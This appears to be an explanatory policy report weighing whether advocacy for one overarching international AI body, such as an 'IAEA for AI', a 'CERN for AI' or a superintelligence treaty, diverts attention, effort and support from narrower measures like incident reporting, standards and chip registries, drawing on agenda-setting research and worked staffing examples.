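# Does advocacy for one overarching international AI institution crowd out narrower governance proposals?

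## The claim and the proposals it concerns

Some critics claim that campaigns for one global AI institution draw attention, effort and political support away from narrower governance proposals.

The dispute is recent. A few companies in a handful of countries develop the most capable AI systems, but the effects of those systems cross borders. In May 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment working paper, recounts that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. In November 2026 he was still pressing governments for a global framework with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within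 a year* (2026). Over the same years, parliaments, standards committees and small groups of states have written much narrower rules. The critics think that campaigning for a single global institution harms this narrower work.

### The large proposals

In this report, an overarching proposal is one that calls for a single international body, or a treaty with such a body, to govern AI risk across most countries and uses. The best known is the "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards, inspects nuclear sites and checks whether states keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like" the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than anything yet built. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would answer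 to an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Developers below that level would face neither licences nor audits, so this worldwide authority would regulate few companies.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes a version that also includes an emergency centre to share information about AI incidents and a system for monitoring advanced AI chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. He also points out that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. When it found Iran in breach of the treaty, it took the case to the UN Security Council, and the outcome then depended on what the major powers wanted.

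"CERN for AI" is harder to define. CERN is the European laboratory where many states pool their money for particle physics. For Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, the AI counterpart is an EU-wide project to develop trustworthy models. In a scheme that the Future of Life Institute (2024) published, it is a single facility for the world's frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. Under the same scheme, a separate agency would let a country accumulate large amounts of computing power only if it had signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Miles Brundage, who has sketched his own version, doubts that the name is worth keeping. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists so many open design choices that nobody could reason about all the possible "CERNs for AI" at once. Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission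 is playing with words*, accuse the Commission of attaching such terms to projects that do not deserve them. The ambiguity matters for the crowding-out claim because one facility for all frontier training would be an overarching institution, while a European laboratory would not. A critic who calls "CERN for AI" a distraction should therefore say which version they mean.

The most demanding proposal is a treaty against superintelligence itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one in full at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point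 operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps the run consumes:

- above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training;
- between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring;
- below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could let developers get round a limit on computing power. The thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times the limit. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they append a staged route towards it.

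There are many more proposals than these three. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them by function into seven models.

| Model | What the body would do | Familiar precedent | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give states a shared account of the facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI |
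| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Host talks and agree informal norms | G7, G20, OECD | Emerging Technology Coalition |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and certify compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Ban, license, inspect, track materials | IAEA | "IAEA for AI" |
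| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of crises and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pool talent and computing power | CERN | "CERN for AI" |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Spread the technology to those without it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Proposals with similar names can differ widely. Two of the forty-nine are for a body called the International AI Organisation, with a slight difference in spelling. One is a discussion forum that would issue non-binding guidance from a neutral country. The other would certify whether a country's AI oversight meets international standards, and countries that failed would face trade barriers. Proposals within a single model vary just as much in ambition. Under joint research, Maas and Villalobos place both an open scientific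 collaboration and a "Multilateral AGI Consortium", which would run the world's only advanced AI facility under a global moratorium on large systems elsewhere. Under enforcement, some proposals contain little more than red lines, meaning specified AI behaviours or uses that an agreement would prohibit. Simon Chesterman's main red line is the weaponisation of AI.

The crowding-out claim applies to bodies with authority over most countries, which fall mainly under enforcement, joint research and the stronger kinds of regulatory coordination. A scientific panel that only publishes reports is also a global AI institution, but it would not govern anything.

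### Narrower measures

Maas and Villalobos also list three ways to govern AI across borders without founding a new institution: a large jurisdiction can adopt domestic regulation that has effects abroad, lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, and existing organisations can extend their work to it. Most narrower measures fall into these three categories. A narrower measure is a rule, agreement or body limited in subject, territory or membership.

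Incident reporting is a current example. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced that seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a text in favour of independent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. It named no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Technical standards are less visible and may matter more. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had begun to write them for AI by 2023, though *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) found little support for implementing them and little oversight or certification. A third measure, so far only an idea, is a registry of advanced AI chips. A fourth is the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, proposed by Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and others to keep an accident between autonomous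 military systems from escalating. Its precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The EU's AI Act, the largest of the five, covers a broad subject but is the law of one jurisdiction. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, puts stricter duties on high-risk ones and provides for fines on companies that break the rules.

Overarching and narrower proposals overlap. Chip tracking is a narrower measure when one government adopts it, but it is also a clause in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. OpenAI suggested that companies could start on parts of its proposed regime voluntarily and that individual countries could follow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools for checking treaty partners' compliance, some of which governments could also use for domestic regulation. Many advocates ask for both kinds of proposal. Marcus,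 a cognitive scientist who wants a CERN for AI and global governance, also called for audits, licensing and safety review before deployment. A campaign for an overarching institution is therefore often partly a campaign for narrower measures, and any estimate of what it crowds out has to account for that.

### What it means to crowd something out

Crowding out is a claim about a difference between two worlds. Take one narrower measure, $i$, and one yardstick: the hours that advocates give it, the attention it gets, the support it enjoys, or whether governments adopt it. Let $N_i(1)$ be what the measure receives when the campaign for an overarching institution takes place, and $N_i(0)$ what it would have received had there been no such campaign. Then the effect of the campaign is

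$$\Delta_i = N_i(1) - N_i(0).$$

The campaign crowds the measure out if $\Delta_i$ is negative and crowds it in if $\Delta_i$ is positive. The yardsticks can give different results, since a bill may lose press coverage and still pass.

Nobody can observe $N_i(0)$, the counterfactual without the campaign. In the year after OpenAI made its proposal, the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers, the White House issued an executive order on AI and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. These measures don't refute the claim of crowding out. The sudden fame of ChatGPT gave governments a reason to act and campaigners a reason to campaign, so both activities would have increased even if the campaign had held the rules back a little. Nor does a failed bill prove the claim, since it might have failed without the campaign. Evidence on the claim has to include some substitute for the counterfactual,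 such as a comparison group in an experiment where only some participants hear the demand for one overarching institution.

The definition also concerns the effects of advocating for a global body, which could crowd out other proposals even if the body were never founded. Several worries in the literature are instead about the effects of having such a body. For example, Ho and colleagues wonder whether an international AI safety project would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, where they may do more good. That problem could be serious, but it would arise only once the project was founded.

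### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that an hour spent on one proposal can't be spent on another. This is true but settles almost nothing, because it leaves open how the hour would otherwise have been spent. Suppose an organisation spends 1,000 hours on a treaty. Without the treaty campaign, its staff would have spent 300 of those hours on an incident-reporting law and 700 on matters unrelated to AI, so the law loses 300 hours. If the treaty also attracts volunteers who would otherwise have ignored AI, and they give 400 hours to the reporting law, then $\Delta_i = -300 + 400 = +100$. The law gains 100 hours overall, even though every hour spent on the treaty could have been spent on something else.

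A stronger version holds that at least one narrower measure loses, so that $\Delta_i < 0$ for some $i$. This is very likely true of any large campaign. For example, a treaty campaign that made chip tracking famous could easily leave diplomats who care about autonomous weapons with a smaller audience. But other measures could still gain a lot, so this version of the claim gives people little reason to change course.

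What the critics need is a net loss:

$$\sum_i w_i \, \Delta_i < 0,$$

where each weight $w_i$ is positive and stands for how much measure $i$ matters. The weights are not a technicality. Someone who fears human extinction will put more on a chip registry than on a ban on social scoring, and someone who works on discrimination may do the reverse, so the two could agree on every $\Delta_i$ and still disagree about the sign of the sum. A net loss implies that at least one measure loses. The reverse does not hold, and opportunity cost by itself implies neither. Nor would a net loss finish the argument, since the campaign might achieve something worth the price.

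### Claims that travel with it

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no ingredient as controllable as enriched uranium and that existing standards bodies and sectoral agencies are better models. Its last sentence adds that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is time taken from more practical solutions. Only this last claim is about crowding out, and the other two could be true even if it were false.

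Whether a global AI institution is feasible does not settle whether advocacy for it crowds out narrower proposals. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. He may well be right, but even a hopeless campaign takes nothing from narrower measures if its supporters would not otherwise have campaigned at all, while a promising one might take a great deal. Feasibility does affect how much harm crowding out does, because if the global body can never exist, it cannot make up for whatever the campaign displaces.

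A related complaint concerns which risks deserve attention rather than how large institutions should be. Brookings published advice that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on AI problems more urgent than existential risk. Opinion researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk lowers concern about AI's immediate harms. But a small measure such as a chip registry may help against extreme risks, and Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a global body with binding powers over all generative AI, including everyday uses. Evidence for the distraction hypothesis would therefore apply only partly to crowding out.

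The claim that decentralised governance is simply better is older. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is highly centralised, and environmental policy is much less so. They weigh six considerations, drawn mostly from the history of other treaties.

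Two considerations favor a central body. First, a strong institution can have influence well beyond its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have left out trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules. Second, a central body would reduce the cost of participation for poor states and civil society groups, which must otherwise pay to take part in many separate forums.

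There are two arguments against centralisation. First, central bodies are slow to set up and brittle afterwards. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree a 38% cut. Second, central bodies have to trade off broad membership against strong obligations. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

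The remaining considerations can favour either a central body or separate ones. Forum shopping, in which governments or campaigners take an issue to whichever venue suits them, let rich countries move intellectual property into the WTO over the protests of developing states. It also let opponents of landmines leave a deadlocked forum and obtain the Ottawa Treaty. Policy coordination is easier within one institution, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, as the trade agreements that merged into the WTO did after some decades. Cihon and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches. They conclude that a central body could be good if designed well but "a fate worse than fragmentation" if designed badly, and that somebody should meanwhile monitor whether the separate arrangements are coordinating by themselves.

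The Carnegie paper favours decentralised governance. It expects a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no single body at the top, as in climate policy. It gives three reasons. Different institutions can do different jobs, such as explaining the science to ministers and regulating military uses. Membership can vary, with everyone present for some issues and only like-minded states for others. Such a system can also make progress on non-binding agreements while treaties are out of reach. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement brings gaps, duplication and more room for rival powers to set up competing bodies. It also reported in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded, which now looks premature. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed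 Guterres was making that call in September 2026. The forecast has held up well, though, as a description of the rules themselves. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, from late 2026, finds a layered arrangement of UN coordination, international standards, national law and independent evaluators.

Cihon and colleagues come close to the crowding-out claim in one passage, where they write that centralisation could make matters worse by "diluting scarce political attention" and by moving discussions away from bodies with experience. They add elsewhere that the public failure of a flagship institution could kill off better proposals. They state these possibilities briefly, and both concern what happens once governments commit to a central body, rather than the earlier stage of campaigning for one.

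The crowding-out claim could be false whichever side of this debate is right. Suppose the Carnegie paper is right that a regime complex is the best available arrangement. A failed campaign for an IAEA for AI might still bring ministers to a conference where they settle for incident reporting, which would advance the narrower proposals. Or suppose AI does need a central authority. Its advocates might recruit people who had never thought about AI policy, and so take no support from other proposals. The claim could also be true in this second case, if the campaign took resources from standards committees but won a global authority that was worth the loss. A critic who thinks a regime complex is better than an agency therefore also needs evidence about the effects of campaigning for one before concluding that the campaign should stop.

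### Five routes

A campaign can have this effect only by changing what somebody does or thinks, and it could do that in five main ways.

- **Advocates' effort.** Organisations put staff, money and bargaining power into the global demand that they would otherwise have put into narrower ones.
- **Public attention.** The global demand takes up room on the agenda, the short list of issues and options that the public, the media or officials attend to at a given time.
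- **Public support.** The sweeping demand makes people think worse of the modest one, a negative radical flank effect (the effect is positive if the modest demand looks more reasonable by comparison).
- **Government delay.** Governments put off their own rules while they wait for a comprehensive agreement.
- **Deliberate deflection.** Companies or states that want no rules endorse a distant global body in order to keep nearer ones away.

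## Advocates' time, money and choice of demands

Advocacy organisations have few staff, small budgets and access to only a few officials. An analyst who spends the year designing a global agency has less time to draft an audit law. Critics who make the crowding-out claim usually mean this trade-off, though they disagree about what the analyst should do instead.

Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, object in their AI Frontiers commentary to time spent on an "IAEA for AI". Almost every use of AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, already falls under some national policy or international body, and Kahn and Horowitz want clear AI-specific standards in each area. Their models for these standards include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization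 and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

This is crowding out only if the people now campaigning for the agency could do standards work, and would do it if the campaign ended. Kahn and Horowitz offer no evidence on either point in AI Frontiers.

A second difficulty is that Kahn and Horowitz's own models are broad in scope. The civil aviation organisation is a worldwide body, and *International AI Institutions* treats it as the precedent for a global AI regulator. The Law of the Sea is among the most sweeping treaties. Kahn and Horowitz object to nuclear-style control, in which a few states restrict access to a scarce material. Someone could accept everything they write about uranium and chips and still campaign for a single global AI body modelled on civil aviation.

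### Whose effort

In August 2024, Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, responded to a leaked draft from the UN's advisory body on AI. The draft proposed a forum where member states would work towards compatible rules, and an exchange that would evaluate technical standards and identify gaps in them. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, Kerry (2024) also used the word "distraction", saying that such a broad role would distract the UN from its more useful job of widening access to AI in poorer countries.

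It is reasonable to say that work on a global agency takes UN Secretariat officials away from narrower work, because their time is limited. The same argument does not apply to campaigners. If a group in London stopped asking for a global agency, the Secretariat would have no more staff to work on access in Kenya or Laos.

Work by Kerry and three co-authors supports the crowding-out claim less than it first appears to. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) wrote that the UN should not displace other efforts and that nobody should aim for a single governing body in the foreseeable future. They noted that setting up the IAEA took decades. But they wanted the existing efforts to run in parallel, and in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defended overlap outright. They compared AI governance to the internet, where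 many routes between two points protect against the failure of any one. They conceded that some initiatives duplicate others, but argued that the duplication produces natural experiments in which some efforts succeed, some survive and some fail.

A critic who accepts this can't dismiss the campaign for a global body merely because others are already working on the same problem. Kerry and colleagues could answer that they were praising a network without a centre, and that a central body would threaten it. But that is an objection to creating the body rather than to spending time campaigning for it.

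### Preparing for a crisis

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* comes closest to making an argument about staffing. He thinks many policy organisations devote a major part of their agendas to research and advocacy for international institutions that would be created before very powerful AI arrives, and that most of this work should change direction.

Leicht's reasons are mainly about incentives. The United States can regulate its own companies on its own authority, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Verification would require the United States and China to expose facilities and models that both increasingly treat as secrets. Other countries have too little leverage to force an agreement. Governments also keep changing their minds about what kind of problem AI is. A bargain that begins with deepfakes and jobs may collapse once ministers decide AI is a security matter.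 Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers and reopened compromises the advisers had settled, and the act nearly failed.

Leicht expects agreements to come in reaction to events. The naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed one danger from one country, and it held for a time. Leaders who negotiate in a crisis, often late at night and with improvised teams, need short provisions that they can adopt one at a time. Leicht therefore wants advocates to write narrow, modular proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". He also wants somebody to brief countries that may host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland,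 Qatar and India.

This is a better argument than an appeal to scarce time, because the people who design treaties could also do the work that Leicht recommends. For example, a lawyer who can draft a treaty's verification chapter can also draft a two-page inspection protocol. Its weak point is Leicht's assumption that a crisis will favour small measures, since he also says that temporary treaties have often prepared the way for broader institutions. In 2026, by contrast, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, saw strong momentum towards regulation and asked why advocates should support "something as weak as the FRONTIER Act" when they might get something more aggressive. Leicht and Segerie could agree on how much time their organisations have and still disagree about what to ask for, because they make different guesses about what frightened governments will sign.

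### One global institution against another

The same argument can favour an overarching institution. In 2026 a drafter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree international limits on AI by the end of that year, criticised the idea of a CERN for AI as a distraction. The drafter thought that AI safety lacked enforcement and political will more than it lacked research, and that politicians would probably build a CERN that was one more laboratory, two or three generations behind the leading companies. A CERN that paused those companies and merged them into one project would do far more for safety, the drafter argued, but their chief executives would never agree to it. The drafter wanted advocates to ask first for a treaty with red lines and then for a verification body like the IAEA.

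Kahn and Horowitz want standards to take priority over an IAEA for AI, while the drafter wants an IAEA to take priority over a CERN for AI. Someone who prefers a CERN could equally object to the time spent on red lines. Deciding which proposal should take priority requires comparing what each would achieve and how likely each is to happen.

The drafter also gave a reason to doubt that the CERN campaign takes much away from the campaign for red lines. When a reader suggested that the IAEA idea had replaced the CERN idea, the drafter replied that the two have separate audiences. People who work on AI safety and international coordination mostly discuss an IAEA, while the CERN proposal belongs to European industrial policy, where it has more money behind it and the European Commission's attention. If that is right, ending the CERN campaign would free some industrial-policy specialists in Brussels,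 but few of them would go on to campaign for red lines.

There is also no single CERN campaign to end. In the same reply, written with the help of the AI model Claude, the drafter cited a catalogue by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the CERN label. Some would build a publicly funded rival to the commercial laboratories or secure computing power for Europe, while others would test models for safety or develop frontier models jointly.

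Chatham House used the same name when it considered whether countries could pool their expertise in a setting removed from politics, as physicists did in 1954. Swissinfo used it for the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. When GCSP, a Geneva centre for security policy, organised a debate on the subject, it had to ask whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a way of sharing costs. Darryl Wright, in a 2023 project for a course on AI governance, could not tell whether the proposals were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

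This makes it difficult to say how much effort "CERN for AI" takes from narrower proposals. Time spent advocating for a data centre in Europe goes to industrial policy and probably takes nothing from AI regulation, while advocating for an institute that tests models may itself be work on a narrower measure. Advocates also change their minds about which version to support. Someone who co-wrote one CERN for AI report said on Silicon Continent that they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading companies.

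### An organisation with ten staff

Suppose an organisation has ten policy staff, all working on a global AI agency that has a 1% chance of being created. A national law on incident reporting has a 60% chance of passing. Whether any of the staff should switch to the law depends on how much one more person would change each of those chances, rather than on which chance is higher.

Suppose the agency would bring 1,000 units of benefit and the law 20. Each person who works on the agency raises its chance of being created by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 units. The first person to work on the law raises its chance of passing by 10 points, which is worth 2 units, because nobody was answering the committee's questions before. Each additional person working on the law adds less.

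| Person moved to the law | Rise in the law's chance | Gain from the law | Loss from the agency | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 points | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Second | 6 points | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Third | 3 points | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Fourth | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The organisation should move three people to work on the law and leave seven working on the agency. The critics are right that it was neglecting the law, and moving the three gains 2.3 units. But they would be wrong to demand that it stop advocating for the agency, even though the agency will almost certainly never exist.

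The result depends heavily on how much each person raises the agency's chance, which nobody can measure. If the figure were 0.2 points instead of 0.05, each person would be worth 2 units there, and moving even the first would gain nothing. If it were 0.01 points, a fourth person should move as well. Leicht's case for changing direction rests, in effect, on the view that the figure is close to zero until a crisis comes. Many treaty campaigners would put it higher. No one has ever founded such an agency for AI, so neither side has a track record to check its estimate against.

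The table's figures also depend on staff being interchangeable, which they often aren't. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute works on "frontier AI diplomacy" and teaches diplomats and civil servants about advanced AI. Somebody who has spent five years in Geneva learning how UN missions negotiate may know nobody on a national parliament's technology committee. If such a person were one-fifth as effective on the law as a specialist, the first move would gain 0.4 units and lose 0.5, so nobody should move. With these numbers, a transfer produces a net gain only if the newcomer is more than a quarter as effective as the specialist.

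Money can be just as hard to shift. A foundation that pays for three of the ten posts because it wants a global agency may stop paying if the organisation switches to incident reporting. It may instead fund another group to run the agency campaign, or spend the money on something other than AI. But an organisation funded by unrestricted donations does choose between the two projects every time it hires, so the critics' complaint has merit in that case.

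Access to officials follows a similar pattern. The diplomat who handles a UN negotiation and the civil servant who drafts a reporting duty usually work in different ministries, so advocates can meet one without giving up a meeting with the other. Competition is greater in a legislature, where the same member may hear about a treaty and a domestic bill in one half-hour. It would also be greater in the crises Leicht describes, when the same few leaders make decisions on every aspect of AI.

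Advocates can gain new access to politicians, though. Gabriel Alfour's organisation ControlAI reaches politicians through cold emails and the public through advertisements. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reported that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 had backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence, although some people had advised it to work on "current issues" instead. These are ControlAI's own figures, and they don't show what those lawmakers would otherwise have supported. But a group that emails strangers creates at least some of its own access, while also using some that others need.

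To measure whether advocating a global institution diverts time and money from narrower proposals, a researcher would need budgets or staff records from several AI policy groups, broken down by demand, from before and after they took up such an institution. Records from comparable groups that never did would show what might have happened anyway. None of the critics provides such data. Kahn and Horowitz cite no figures for time or money, and Kerry and his co-authors do not discuss how campaigners spend theirs. Leicht's claim that such proposals are a "major part" of many agendas rests on one recent example, a call for an AI organisation modelled on the satellite body Intelsat, and agendas are a poor guide to how groups spend their money and staff time. The drafter of the Red Lines call does not estimate how much the CERN campaign takes from other campaigns.

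### Work that serves both

Overarching and narrower proposals overlap, so some of the work treaty advocates do, such as defining a serious incident or designing a test for dangerous capabilities, is also useful to people who want a national law.

Take one post in a global campaign, and measure its effect on a narrower law in units of one full-time specialist. Let $f$ be the share of the post that would have gone to the law without the campaign, and $t$ the effectiveness of its holder there compared with a specialist. Let $s$ be the amount of useful work that the post supplies to the law as a by-product. The effect on the law is then

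$$\Delta = s - f\,t.$$

If 30% of the post would have gone to the law, and its holder would have been half as effective as a specialist, the law loses the equivalent of 0.15 of a specialist's post, or six hours of a forty-hour week. Six hours' worth of usable material a week would make up for that, and anything more would be a net gain for the law, or crowding in.

$s$ often appears to be above zero. Kerry pointed out that definitions developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ended up in both binding European Union law and UN resolutions. Segerie recounted that the EU AI Office asked outside groups to produce the evaluations it needed to enforce the AI Act, and that many organisations applied and formed consortia. But he added that much of the research that would have helped with the EU's Code of Practice came too slowly, so the supply of such work does fall short of demand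 and the hours spent on it matter.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford paper, also supports this reply. It compares three international regimes: one that stops the technology from spreading, one that restricts AI and verifies compliance, and an international monopoly on the most advanced systems. The paper concludes that it is too early to say which is most feasible, but that a variety of policies would be beneficial under all three. An organisation unsure which global arrangement it wants could start with those policies and lose little if it later changed its mind.

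Some treaty work has no such second use. Drafting voting rules for an executive council or studying which city should host a laboratory doesn't help anyone write an audit law. Even when a treaty and a national law cover the same subject, they can require different methods. A national regulator can order a company to open its records, so it has less need for the elaborate technical methods that would let the United States check on China. Leicht's advice about modular drafting is useful here whether or not his forecast is right. If a treaty fails, a ministry can still reuse an inspection clause that was written to stand alone, but not one that makes sense only inside a 60-page treaty.

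### What the Red Lines call left out

Advocates also have to decide what goes into a joint appeal. Adding a demand takes almost no staff time, but it may mean fewer signatures, because each signatory has to accept the whole text.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not explicitly ask for an IAEA for AI. Whether to do so was the drafters' last big hesitation, according to the one who criticised the CERN idea. They left it out mostly to gain wider support, because the phrase sounded technical to non-specialists and "red lines" needed no explanation. The same drafter thinks red lines mean little unless an independent body can verify them, so the campaign put off a demand that at least one drafter considered necessary.

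The drafters kept both the agency and their examples of specific red lines out of the main text, for much the same reason: each added detail gives some potential signatory a reason to refuse. They moved the examples to a list of questions and answers, as Segerie explained to someone who had objected that the central question was what the lines are. The critics might take the agency's omission as support, since experienced campaigners judged that naming a global institution would shrink their coalition and chose the simpler request. But a list of particular prohibited uses is about as narrow as a demand can be, and it was left out too, so the omission shows less about the size of demands than about the effect of detail. Nobody circulated a second version that asked for an agency, so we can't tell how many fewer people would have signed it.

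## Competition for public and political attention

A campaign for a global AI body also competes for the attention of journalists and ministers. If they give AI policy a fixed amount of attention, each article or meeting about an international agency leaves less for narrower measures such as audits and incident reporting. But if the campaign increases the attention they give AI policy, narrower measures may get more than they would have otherwise, even if the agency takes a larger share of the total.

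### Limits on attention

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which social problems compete. Each arena of public debate, such as the news media, has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to stay in an arena. They also thought that a problem that succeeds in one arena can grow in others.

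*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) gives figures for some of these limits. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times usually carried eight. When surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named at most four or five on average. Cable channels and newsletters had added a great deal of material, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues in the news. He considered the audience's limit the most fundamental, because people can't deal with many issues at once, however much news reaches them.

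Governments can work on many issues at once because they have many committees and offices, but their leaders have less capacity. *Policy & Politics*, in its 2026 student reading list, describes a "serial shift", in which policymakers stop handling issues side by side and focus on one at a time, while others go unaddressed. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, used fifty years of data to study how American policymakers choose which problems to deal with. Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping write in *What draws political elites' attention and why* that policies on an issue will not change if the issue attracts no political attention.

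*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to AI. It argued that governments pass only so many laws each year and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. It concluded that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert attention from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. But it conceded that discussing a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety. If both claims are true, whether the smaller problems lose attention overall depends partly on how much new attention arrives.

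### The deficit, the Gulf War and the recession

Zhu tested his theory on the three issues that most concerned Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He compared 16 national polls with the number of stories on the front page of The New York Times and on three networks' evening news, over 48 weeks.

With the time lags left out, his model is

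$$\Delta P = b\,(M \times Q) - c\,(N \times P).$$

$P$ is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and $M$ is the amount of news about it. $Q$ is the share that names a competing issue, and $N$ is the amount of news about that issue. The first term represents the people whom news about an issue draws away from its competitors, and the second represents the people the issue loses to them. If the agenda is zero-sum, both $b$ and $c$ are positive for every pair of issues.

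The deficit and the Gulf War followed this pattern. News about each drew people who had been concerned about the other, with coefficients of about 0.5 in both directions. Public concern about the deficit grew around the government shutdown of October 1990. Concern about the war grew after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again when the allies built up their forces.

The recession was an exception, because news about the deficit and news about the war each produced a statistically significant increase in the number of people concerned about it. Zhu's explanation is that reporters covering the deficit or the war often speculated about damage to the economy. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant.

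Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships ran in the direction he had predicted. But two of those four were not statistically significant, which leaves two clear cases of competition and two clear cases of the opposite. He also acknowledged that his three issues covered only 40% of the public's concerns, and that a pattern in national totals may not hold for individuals.

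Three decades later, Zhu returned to the question with far more data. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They found the public agenda "essentially competitive", with no change in the balance over time. Issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression, were more likely to rise together. Some of the competition may come from the poll question itself, because respondents who are allowed to name only one or two problems have to drop one to add another. Critics had raised this objection to earlier agenda studies, and Zhu had answered it in 1992 with surveys that set no limit on the number of problems.

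These results support the view that AI competes with inflation or war for a place on the agenda. They offer less support for the idea that an international AI agency competes with a law on incident reporting, because both respond to the same problem. The recession may be the better comparison. A journalist who writes about a proposed agency has to explain what it would prevent, and could easily mention incidents that companies were not required to report. Zhu cites research that found news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases to be either independent or mutually reinforcing.

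Closely related subjects can still compete for attention. After the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, the government and the ferry's owner were rival targets for blame, and attention to one displaced attention to the other across online news, blogs and Twitter. So two proposals won't necessarily help each other just because they are both about AI.

### When the total grows

Suppose that without a campaign for a global AI body, AI policy would get 100 units of attention in a year, with 10 going to proposals for such a body and 90 to narrower measures. If the campaign raises the global body's share to 25%, narrower measures will get less attention than before unless the total rises to at least 120 units.

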